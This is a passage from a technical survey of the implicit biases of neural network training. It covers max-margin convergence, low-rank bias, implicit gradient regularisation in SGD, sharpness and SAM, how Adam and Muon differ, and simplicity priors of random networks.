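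### Classification and the widest margin

The usual loss for classifiers has no minimum when some weight vector w classifies every training example correctly. With labels yₙ = ±1, the logistic loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−yₙ w·xₙ)), so scaling up such a w always lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore makes the weights grow without limit. Only their direction affects the predicted classes, so the question becomes which direction they approach.

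Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, identified that direction for linear classifiers. The margin of a classifier is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. They proved that, for a small enough step size,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where t counts steps and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ has the smallest L2 norm among all weights with yₙ w·xₙ ≥ 1 for every n, and this is the direction with the widest margin. It is also the solution that a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, finds by design.

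Gradient descent reaches the widest-margin solution because the loss has an exponential tail. Once an example is well classified, its contribution to the gradient scales roughly as exp(−yₙ w·xₙ), so the examples nearest the boundary dominate as the weights grow. The weights end up growing along a positive combination of these examples, which is the condition that defines the widest-margin solution. Unlike in least squares, the starting point does not affect the solution, because it becomes negligible as the weights grow.

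Gradient descent approaches the widest-margin direction very slowly. The loss falls as 1/t, but the gap between the current direction and the widest-margin one falls only as 1/log t, so halving the gap means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a faster scheme with an adaptive learning rate, which shrinks the gap by a constant factor per step. Vardi also points to Ohad Shamir's result that the classifier has a large margin on most of the training examples long before this limit, which is enough for good generalisation.

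Soudry and colleagues illustrated the effect with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

| Epoch (pass through the data) | L2 norm of last layer | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled while validation error fell. The theory explains this, since larger weights make every prediction more confident, including the wrong ones. Stopping training when the validation loss rose would have given a worse classifier. The table is weaker evidence that the margin itself lowered the error, because most of the drop came before epoch 400, while the network was still misclassifying some training examples. The next 3,600 epochs lowered the error by 0.2 points.

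The theorem applies only to gradient descent on losses with an exponential tail. Other optimisers can widen a different margin. *Watch Your Step* (2026) reports from earlier work that sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, is biased towards the widest margin in a different norm.

### Networks whose output scales with their weights

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to many deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any positive c multiplies its output by cᴸ for some fixed L. Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units (the hinges of the random-label section) are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers, if they have no bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. Because scaling up the weights also scales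 up the output, Lyu and Li divided the smallest yₙf(xₙ) in the training set by ‖θ‖ᴸ and called the result the normalised margin.

They assumed that at some point the training loss falls low enough to guarantee that every training example is correct. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and its gap from the true one shrinks to zero. The direction of the weights approaches what optimisation theory calls a KKT point of the problem

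minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yₙf(xₙ) ≥ 1 for every n.

A KKT point meets the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, much as a point with zero gradient does for an unconstrained one. For linear classifiers it is always the optimum, but for deep networks it may not even be a local optimum, so the theorem does not guarantee the widest margin. The version for gradient descent requires smooth activations, and the version for ReLU networks covers only gradient flow.

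After 10,000 epochs of training on MNIST, a convolutional network's normalised margin was about 0.00018 and still rising slowly. A schedule that raised the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012. The margin also rose in networks with bias terms, which the theorem does not cover. Longer training made the networks noticeably more robust to small changes in the images.

A preference for wide margins in weight space can favour different functions in different architectures. Vardi reports that a fully connected linear network, which has no non-linear units, reaches the same widest-L2-margin classifier as a single layer. If every weight matrix is diagonal, so that each input has its own chain of k weights, gradient flow favours wide margins measured by the 2/k quasi-norm, which favours weights of exactly zero. With two layers, this is the L1 norm. For the single training input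 (1, 2), the widest L1 margin lies along (0, 1) and the widest L2 margin along (1, 2).

All these theorems describe training that never stops, where the starting weights no longer affect the result. In practice training does stop, and the starting weights may matter. Vardi cites a study of diagonal networks in which training stopped at a fixed loss, such as 10⁻¹⁰. When the starting weights were large relative to that target, the L2 norm described the solution training reached, as in lazy regression.

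### Large singular values first

In some problems, the solution is a whole matrix. In matrix completion, for example, the training data are a few entries of an unknown matrix, and the task is to predict the rest. A matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. The rank of the matrix is the number of non-zero singular values, so a low-rank matrix is simple in the same way as a weight vector with many zeros.

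Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how a linear network with two weight matrices learns such patterns. They assumed uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that let each pattern develop independently. If s is a pattern's strength in the data and u its strength in the network so far, then

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The factor u makes learning slow at first, because a pattern that the network barely represents produces barely any gradient. Growth then speeds up and levels off at s. Starting from u₀, a pattern reaches half its final strength after a time of about (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀). With u₀ = 10⁻⁶, a pattern of strength 10 gets there at 0.81τ and a pattern of strength 1 at 6.9τ. When the strong one is half learned, the weak one has grown only to about 0.000005. The loss therefore falls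 in stages, with long plateaus between sudden drops. Simulations from small random weights followed nearly the same curves, and so did a network with non-linear units on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues expected that match to depend on the task.

In their setting the data determine the whole matrix, so the order of learning doesn't affect where training ends. The order does matter when entries are missing, because if a few strong patterns are enough to fit the known entries, the loss reaches zero before the weak ones have grown.

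Greater depth makes large singular values grow faster relative to small ones. If a singular value is a product of N equal factors, σ = aᴺ, gradient flow changes a at a rate proportional to aᴺ⁻¹. Since σ changes Naᴺ⁻¹ times as fast as a, it changes at a rate proportional to a²ᴺ⁻² = σ^(2−2/N). *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) derived this exponent for products of N full matrices. With one matrix the exponent is 0, so large and small singular values change at the same rate under the same loss gradient. With two, a singular value of 0.1 grows 10 times as fast as one of 0.01. With three it grows about 22 times as fast, and with four about 32 times.

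Arora and colleagues tested this on random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. Every factor was a full 100-by-100 matrix, so nothing in the model limited the rank. Products of three or four matrices recovered the missing entries much more accurately than products of two when few entries were known, but all depths did well when many were known.

### A case that no norm describes

The nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, is the matrix counterpart of the L1 norm. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent on a product of two matrices, with small steps and a start near zero, ends at the interpolating matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order in which they are multiplied makes no difference. Arora and colleagues extended the proof to any depth, which agrees with the finding that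 the squared-weight model favours L1 at every depth. But their experiments did not fit the conjecture when few entries were known. The learned matrices had a larger nuclear norm than the matrix that minimises it, but a lower effective rank, a smooth version of rank.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives the example of a 2-by-2 matrix with 1 in the top right and bottom left corners, 0 in the bottom right, and an unknown entry x in the top left. Every value of x fits the three known entries. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1, and minimising any other norm also keeps x within a bounded range. But the effective rank falls as x grows. At x = 100 the singular values are 100.01 and 0.01, so the matrix is almost of rank 1.

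Every matrix that fits the data has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1, where x is the unobserved entry. Razin and Cohen proved that under gradient flow, with starting layers balanced in size, the determinant of the product of the layers never changes sign. If it starts positive, as it does for half of all random starts, the network can get closer and closer to fitting the data but can never fit it exactly. When the off-diagonal entries are near 1 and the bottom right entry is a small number ε, a positive determinant requires xε to be greater than about 1, so |x| must exceed about 1/|ε|. As the loss goes to zero, so does ε, which means that every norm of the matrix goes to infinity and its effective rank falls towards 1.

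In the experiments, which used ordinary small steps, the unknown entry x grew as the loss fell, and the effect was much stronger at depth 3 or more than at depth 2. The example is special, and the result does not cover the half of starts with a negative determinant. If the known 0 is changed to a small non-zero number, x stays finite but still ends up far from the value that would minimise a norm. When many entries are known, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm is usually also the one with the lowest rank, so experiments cannot distinguish the two preferences. But a single exception refutes the claim that gradient descent on matrix products always minimises some norm.

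Razin and Cohen proposed rank as the better description. As later evidence for this, Vardi reports that gradient flow from an infinitesimally small initialisation matches a procedure that raises the rank one step at a time, and only as needed to fit the data.

### Nonlinear networks

Results for non-linear networks are much less complete, especially with squared error. Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir showed in 2021 that even a single ReLU unit has no exact implicit penalty, because any function of the final weights that is always smallest at the solution gradient flow reaches from zero must be constant everywhere except at zero. The L2 norm is still a rough guide, since the solution's norm is at most twice the smallest that fits the data. With two layers of ReLU units, gradient flow does not in general favour low-rank weight matrices either, which is evidence against rank as a universal answer.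 Under the stronger assumption that the training inputs are all perpendicular to one another, two-layer ReLU networks with suitable starting weights do reach the interpolating solution with the smallest L2 norm.

For classification, the homogeneous theorem remains the main result, and researchers are still extending it. Many practical architectures fall outside the original theorem because they have bias terms or skip connections. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies the same question for two other optimisers and cites earlier work on certain non-homogeneous networks.

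Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder still to analyse. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) studies a stripped-down attention model that has to find an earlier item matching the current one and copy what came with it. Although the model is trained on squared error, and finite solutions exist for some datasets, in a range of experiments the weights kept growing and lined up with a widest-margin separator, until attention fell almost entirely on the matching item. The paper proves this for gradient descent, but only on the minimal model and only if the weights meet certain conditions throughout training.

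## Do step size, noise and the choice of optimiser change what is learned?

Many of the results in the last section describe gradient flow, whose steps are infinitely small. Real training takes finite steps, computes each from a small batch, and often uses an optimiser other than plain gradient descent. All three can change which solution training reaches.

### The penalty hidden in a finite step

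Gradient descent computes the gradient once and then moves in a straight line. Gradient flow keeps turning as the gradient changes. Over a time η, the flow moves the weights by about

−η∇L + (η²/2) H∇L,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A gradient descent step of size η has only the first term. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, looked for a modified loss whose gradient flow would follow the discrete steps more closely. To first order in η, it is

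L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖².

The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so over a time η the added term moves the weights by −(η²/2)H∇L. This cancels the second-order term of the flow and leaves the plain gradient step. For example, if the loss is ½w² and η is 0.2, one gradient descent step from w = 1 reaches 0.8. In the same time, gradient flow reaches 0.819 on the original loss and 0.803 on the modified loss.

This penalty appears only when we compare the update with gradient flow; it is not a term added to the update. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that comparing the update with −η∇L would show no penalty.

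Barrett and Dherin illustrate the effect with a model that predicts a·b·x and has a single training example. Suppose the example is x = 1 with target 2, so that every pair with ab = 2 fits perfectly. The squared gradient norm is 2(a² + b²)L, so the hidden penalty favours small values of a² + b² along the way. Starting from a = 3 and b = 0, training ends here:

| Step size | a | b | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|
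| Infinitely small | 3.07 | 0.65 | 9.85 |
| 0.1 | 3.01 | 0.66 | 9.52 |
| 0.15 | 2.92 | 0.68 | 9.02 |

All three solutions compute the same function, 2x, so in this model the step size changes the weights but not the predictions. In larger networks, different solutions usually predict differently. Barrett and Dherin found that larger step sizes led networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to flatter minima with lower test error. Adding the penalty explicitly, at a strength they chose, also improved a network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is better evidence that the penalty helps than the step-size results are, because changing the step size also changes other aspects of training.

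The hidden penalty affects only the path that training takes. At a perfect fit the gradient is zero and so is the penalty, so the modified loss has the same global minima as the original. The penalty doesn't help training escape a poor local minimum. The formula fails for very large steps, where the terms that the derivation drops become important.

### What small batches add

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to SGD. They assumed that the training set is divided into m batches and that each batch is used once per epoch. Averaged over all orders of the batches, the weights stay close to gradient flow on

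L + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ‖²,

where Lₖ is the loss on batch k. This can be split into the full-batch penalty and an extra term:

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ − ∇L‖².

The extra term is large where gradients differ between batches. If one batch has a gradient of 3 and the other has −3, the full gradient is zero and full-batch descent stops, but SGD still has a penalty of (η/4)·9. The term is roughly proportional to η divided by the batch size. This agrees with practitioners' existing rule that halving the batch size has much the same effect on test accuracy as doubling the step size.

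Smith and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, training for 6,400 epochs. With the ordinary loss, the best step size for test accuracy was 2⁻⁶, 16 times the best step size for training accuracy. They then trained with steps of only 2⁻⁹ and added the penalty explicitly, replacing η in its formula with a free coefficient. Test accuracy rose, and the best coefficient was also 2⁻⁶. With that penalty in place, the same step size was best for both training and test accuracy, and most of the benefit of large steps disappeared.

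Many researchers had attributed SGD's advantage to the noise in its gradients, which might shake the weights out of bad minima. To separate noise from the penalty, Smith and colleagues took n small steps on each batch. For the same total movement per batch, this keeps the noise the same to first order but divides the penalty by n. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with 16, even though the network trained with 16 steps per batch made 16 times as many updates.

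The derivation assumes that mη, the number of batches times the step size, is small, and Smith and colleagues call this an extreme approximation. In their CIFAR-10 runs, with 32 images per batch, mη was about 24 at the best step size. The experiments therefore support the formula well outside the range where the proof applies.

If the penalty on gradient norms is what matters, training without batch noise should work once that penalty is added by hand. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, this way, computing each step from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. It reached 95.68% accuracy on held-out images, comparable to a strong SGD baseline. Accuracy stayed above 95% when they also removed random data augmentation, which left nothing random in the gradient. They needed many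 more steps, a cap on the length of the gradient, and an explicit penalty on gradient norms.

This is a counterexample to the claim that good generalisation requires random batches. It does not show that plain full-batch descent matches SGD, since Geiping and colleagues' default full-batch runs ended in sharp minima and did poorly on both training and test data. SGD also gets the benefit with far less computation. Its noise and hidden penalty disappear once the network fits every example exactly, unless something such as weight decay keeps pushing the weights away from the fit, which a later section covers.

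### Sharpness and sharpness-aware minimisation

The sharpness of a minimum is how fast the training loss rises when the weights move slightly. One common measure is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the steepest direction. Another is the largest rise in loss within some distance ρ of the weights. In the model a·b·x with x = 1, the largest eigenvalue at a perfect fit is a² + b², so larger steps led to flatter minima in the table above.

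A large step size also rules out sharp minima directly. At a distance w from a minimum with curvature k, the loss is about ½kw², and one step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηk. If k is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training cannot settle there. Geiping and colleagues review experiments in which the sharpness rose during full-batch training until the loss spiked. Training then recovered and continued with the sharpness near 2/η.

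*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) summarises two theoretical reasons to expect flat minima to generalise better. The weights at a flat minimum can be rounded with little harm, so they take fewer digits to describe, and models with short descriptions should generalise better. Changing the weights also shifts the boundary between classes, so if small changes do no harm, the boundary must lie some distance from the training examples. Nitish Keskar and colleagues found experimental support in 2016, when training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy.

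Pierre Foret and colleagues turned the idea into an optimiser in 2020. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) aims to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights:

minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ + δ) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

Finding the exact maximum at each step would be too expensive, so SAM approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient g = ∇L(θ).
2. Move uphill by δ = ρ g/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient there, and use it to update the original weights: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + δ).

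Each SAM update computes two gradients. For small ρ, the second is about g + ρHg/‖g‖, which is the gradient of L + ρ‖∇L‖. SAM therefore adds almost the same penalty that finite steps add as a side effect, except that the norm is not squared and the user sets the penalty's strength.

The third step is odd because it uses a gradient computed at one point to update weights at another. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, warn that this does not necessarily minimise the worst-case loss. They plotted the loss around ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset. The gradient from the uphill point pointed more closely towards the worst nearby point than the ordinary gradient did, so stepping against it moved the weights away from that point more effectively. But it was often a poor approximation of the direction to the worst point, and taking several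 uphill steps instead of one could make it worse.

Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, derived a limit on how sharp a minimum SAM can settle in. Close to a perfect fit, and under several simplifying assumptions, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most

(bΓ / 2ρη²)^(1/3),

where b is the batch size and Γ is a bound on the average gradient norm. Doubling ρ lowers this limit by about a fifth. They trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100 and found that a larger ρ generally went with a flatter minimum, as the formula predicts. Test accuracy, however, could fall when ρ was very large, so the flattest networks were not always the best.

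### Objections to flatness

In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected that the same function can have different sharpness depending on the weights used to compute it. In the model a·b·x, for example, setting (a, b) to either (1.41, 1.41) or (20, 0.1) gives roughly 2x, but the sharpness is about 4 in the first case and 400 in the second. In a deep ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by it also leaves the function unchanged. Any such network that generalises well therefore has arbitrarily sharp versions that generalise equally well. Some newer measures of sharpness scale each perturbation to the size of the weights it changes, which removes much of this problem.

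Flatness does not always correlate with good test results. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, which found that flatness can correlate with higher accuracy on data like the training data. On data that differed from the training set, flatness could fail to predict accuracy or even correlate with lower accuracy.

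Fan and colleagues found a different exception by varying the amount of data. They trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, and ran similar tests on CIFAR-10. All the networks fitted the smallest subset, so the researchers could compare them on the same loss surface. To estimate the volume of each minimum, they measured how far the weights could move in each of 500 random directions before the training loss passed 0.1.

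The networks trained on the smallest subset had the minima with the largest volumes and the worst test accuracy. Networks trained on more data generalised much better, but their minima were smaller and sharper on the small subset's loss surface. Adding data shrank almost all the minima, but those of the poor solutions shrank faster, until those of the good solutions were relatively large. This would explain why training on little data does not find the good solutions, even though they exist and fit that data perfectly.

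The pattern did not hold on a spiral-shaped classification problem or on modular arithmetic, where training found smaller minima than some that it missed. The volume estimates are also rough, because in high dimensions they depend mostly on the longest of the sampled directions. When Fan and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and varied the batch size, larger volumes went with better test accuracy, as in the older work. Flatness is therefore a reasonable guide to how well networks generalise when they were trained on the same data in similar ways, but a poor one when the amount of data differs.

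### What else SAM favours

SAM often improves test accuracy, but Deng and Pang cite earlier work by Kaiyue Wen and colleagues showing that flatness alone cannot explain this. In *Minor First, Major Last*, Moon, Si and Yun (2026) found that SAM has another preference in the last section's two-layer diagonal networks, where each weight on the input is a product of two trainable weights. Their main example has a single training input, (1, 2), with a positive label. Gradient descent on this example eventually produces a network that relies almost entirely on the second coordinate.

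One version of SAM moves every weight uphill by the same distance ρ. If both layers start at the same positive values, each weight w then follows

dw/dt = x(w − ρ),

apart from a rescaling of time, where x is the corresponding input. A weight that starts above ρ grows, and one that starts below it shrinks until its product reaches zero. With ρ = 1 and starting values of 1.5 for the first input and 0.5 for the second, the model ends up relying on the first input alone. It still classifies the training example correctly, but by the weaker feature.

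The standard version of SAM, which moves a total distance ρ, approaches the same solution as gradient descent if it reaches zero loss. Along the way, it can rely on the smaller input first and shift to the larger one later. Real training stops after a finite time, so this temporary preference could affect the final network. Moon and colleagues also report supporting experiments on real data, but their theory covers only linear models with this special structure, and their detailed analysis of the path to the solution covers only a single training example.

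### Adam and gradient descent

Because Adam gives every weight its own step size, weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a proof that, among linear classifiers, Adam approaches the one with the widest margin when the size of the weights is measured only by the largest absolute weight. For the single training input (1, 2), the weights approach the direction (1, 2) under gradient descent and (1, 1) under Adam.

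Finite steps do not usually give Adam the implicit bias towards small gradients that they give SGD. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) repeated Barrett and Dherin's calculation for Adam and found a correction that involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Depending on the settings and the stage of training, the correction either penalises this sum or, more typically, works against reducing it.

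Vasudeva and colleagues compared gradient descent with Adam on a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Their dataset has two useful inputs. One class is a single cluster of points on the left, and the other is two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best possible boundary between the classes is bent. Gradient descent learned a straight vertical line, which uses only the first input, while Adam learned a bent boundary close to the best one.

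This is because a hidden unit that responds to both right-hand clusters gets opposite vertical pulls, which nearly cancel, while the horizontal pulls add up. Gradient descent follows the larger horizontal pull. Adam without its running averages uses only the sign of each gradient, so the small remaining vertical pull counts as much as the horizontal one. Vasudeva and colleagues proved this for that simplified Adam, with unlimited data and a linear loss. In their experiments with ordinary Adam and 5,000 training points, the bent boundary improved test accuracy by 0.32 percentage points, and by about 0.6 when the clusters were closer together.

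The difference was much larger when the training data contained a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. Vasudeva and colleagues put a red patch on images of the digit 0 and a green patch on images of 1 and 2, then swapped the colours at test time. The network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of test images correctly, compared with 86% for the one trained with Adam. The SGD network also agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

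They then compared the optimisers on harder datasets. The figures below are accuracy in per cent on the worst group, meaning the kind of example that the network handles least well, such as a waterbird photographed on land:

| Dataset | What to predict | Spurious feature | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | Car or truck | A digit above the picture | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 72.0 | 73.4 |
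| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Mentions of a demographic group | 43.7 | 69.6 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the gaps between SGD and Adam are smaller than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy was also 11 points lower, so part of the gap may come from worse training. MultiNLI is stronger evidence, because the average accuracies differed by less than two points. On Dominoes, both networks mostly followed the digit, although the one trained with Adam had learned more about the vehicles. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam.

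### Muon and the loss of an order

Muon is a newer optimiser that trains networks faster than Adam on some benchmarks, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 language model. It treats each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix G can be written as USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values and U and V hold the matching directions. Muon takes G to be a running sum of recent gradients and updates the weights by

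W ← W − ηUVᵀ.

Leaving out S sets every non-zero singular value of the update to 1. A pattern with strength 10 in the gradient then moves the weights as much as one with strength 0.1. In practice, Muon uses a fast approximation to this calculation.

As the last section explained, gradient descent on a linear network with small starting weights learns strong patterns before weak ones. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) find that with a simplified Muon with no running sum, all patterns grow at the same speed, and the weak ones finish first because they have less far to grow. This avoids the long plateaus in the loss, but training no longer passes through simple solutions on its way to complex ones.

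The first experiment used a small convolutional network and MNIST digits. Every training image had one extra bright pixel whose position depended on the digit, so a network could use either the handwriting or the pixel. The researchers then tested the networks on digits without the extra pixel, and on images where the pixel indicated a different digit from the handwriting.

The network trained with SGD relied on the handwriting alone for much longer than the one trained with Muon. On the conflicting images, the SGD network ended up following the handwriting more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Both networks had learned both features, since a linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer could recover either one perfectly, but the optimiser had changed which feature had more influence on the answer.

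When the extra pixel was dim, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on plain digits than Muon, but when it was bright, Muon did better. Dragutinović and colleagues explain this by arguing that SGD concentrates on the strongest feature, which helps when that is the handwriting and hurts when it is the pixel, while Muon learns both together in either case. The same pattern appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the extra pixel, and Adam behaved like Muon.

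This also helps to reconcile the results with those of Vasudeva and colleagues, whose spurious features, such as a coloured patch, were easy for SGD to learn. Adam's more even learning helps in that case. Which optimiser is safer against spurious features depends on whether the spurious feature is stronger than the real one.

A second experiment tested whether networks find a structure that several tasks share. The task was to map the numbers 1 to 4 to four fixed output vectors. The network had seven input sources, each with its own code for the four numbers, and seven output channels. Each source and channel had its own layer, and all shared a middle hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel.

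Both SGD and the simplified Muon fitted the 14 training combinations perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right answers on the 35 unseen combinations, but the Muon network mostly failed on them. The SGD network's hidden layer had an approximate rank of 4, which is the size of the underlying task, while the Muon network's hidden layer had a much higher rank. With gradient descent, a route through the hidden layer that is used by every combination receives gradients from all of them, so it grows faster than routes used by only one. Muon removes this advantage by making the singular values of its updates equal, so the network can fit each combination separately.

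In the last experiment, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer to count round a cycle of eight numbers with skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on a skip of −2. The network trained with SGD handled the new skip nearly as well as the skip of 2, but those trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW did not. Introducing the skips in stages did not help the Muon network. The AdamW network did learn the new skip when the researchers switched on its weights in stages, although success depended heavily on the learning rate.

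These models are all very small, and each run took minutes on a single graphics processor. SGD also lost its advantage on the cycle task when Dragutinović and colleagues switched to cross-entropy loss, or added layer normalisation (which rescales each layer's activations) or extra fully connected layers. Neither SGD nor Muon then learned the unseen skip. Language models normally use all three, so the experiment gives little reason to expect SGD to generalise better than Muon at their scale.

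## Does the preference come from the architecture or from the optimiser?

The comparisons in the last section changed the optimiser and kept the architecture fixed. To see what the architecture contributes by itself, researchers draw the weights at random, skip training, and record which function the network computes.

### Functions from random weights

The smallest case is a single unit with one input x, which is either 0 or 1. The unit answers "yes" if wx + b is positive and "no" otherwise, where w and b are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1. The answer at x = 0 depends on the sign of b, and the answer at x = 1 on the sign of w + b. Because both numbers contain b, their signs agree more often than not:

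| Function | Answer at 0 | Answer at 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | yes | yes | 3/8 |
| Always no | no | no | 3/8 |
| Yes only at 1 | no | yes | 1/8 |
| Yes only at 0 | yes | no | 1/8 |

The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f. Here each constant function is three times as probable as each of the others, even though the weights are drawn without reference to functions. After one training example, "yes" at x = 0, two functions still fit, and "always yes" has three quarters of their combined probability. A unit drawn at random from those that fit will therefore usually predict "yes" at x = 1, without any training.

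Larger networks show a far stronger version of this. A Boolean function takes a string of bits and answers yes or no. With seven bits there are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. In 2019 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that random ReLU networks strongly favour the simple ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, give the relation as

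P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants and K(f) estimates the function's complexity. To compute K, write the 128 answers in a fixed order as a string of 0s and 1s, and measure how far a Lempel–Ziv method (the family behind zip files) can compress it. The string for "always no" compresses to almost nothing, while a string of coin flips hardly compresses at all.

### Weakening the bias

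Random networks favour simple functions, but this does not prove that trained networks generalise for that reason. Mingard and colleagues point out that earlier work could not vary this bias much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible. They varied it in networks with tanh units, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1, by changing the standard deviation of the initial weights, σ_w. As σ_w increases, a deep tanh network becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and random networks compute more complex functions. With ReLU units the prior hardly changes, because larger weights mostly rescale the output without changing the yes-or-no answer.

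The researchers trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they fitted them perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training set, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test inputs, as the no-free-lunch argument predicts. When the target function was simple, networks with an initial weight scale of σ_w = 8 generalised much worse than those with σ_w = 1. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

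Mingard and colleagues estimate that, even with the weaker bias at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If the probability of each one falls as 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity receives about the same total probability, which is nearly what they measured at σ_w = 1. If it falls only as 2^(−K/2), the total at level K grows as 2^(K/2), so nearly all random networks are complex even though each simple function is far more probable than any one complex function.

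σ_w could also have produced these results through the optimiser, since Woodworth and colleagues found that large initial weights push training into the lazy regime and raise test error. To check whether the prior was enough to explain the results, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome of training without simulating it. A function with error rate ε fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)ᵐ. Multiplying this by the prior gives the probability that a random network which fits the data has a particular complexity. The predictions closely matched the SGD variant's results over 1,000 initialisations, for targets of different complexity and for both values of σ_w. This is good evidence that the prior explains the preference, at least for networks and problems this small.

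On MNIST and CIFAR-10, increasing σ_w or the number of layers also made tanh networks generalise worse, and random networks became more complex by a measure based on how densely decision boundaries are packed. The researchers could not calculate the Bayesian prediction for these datasets, so the rival explanation has not been ruled out for images.

The choice of activation function thus determines how much the initial weights affect the prior. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) also cites a 2024 finding by Damien Teney and colleagues that, across most of its weight space, an untrained network computes functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low.

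### The volume hypothesis

If the architecture already favours functions that generalise well, good generalisation may not depend on a bias in SGD. The volume hypothesis holds that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the volume. Sampling uniformly from the weights that fit the data would then work about as well as SGD.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested this with a procedure called guess-and-check. It draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, keeps the network if it classifies all the training examples correctly, and otherwise discards it and draws again. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and trained it on between 2 and 32 examples from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. A network of this size can fit that many examples and still get every test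 image wrong.

The guessed networks reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's when Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar normalised loss. They normalised the weights first because scaling them up lowers the loss once every example is classified correctly. They acknowledge in their slides that SGD would do much better without this grouping, since most guessed networks have a higher loss.

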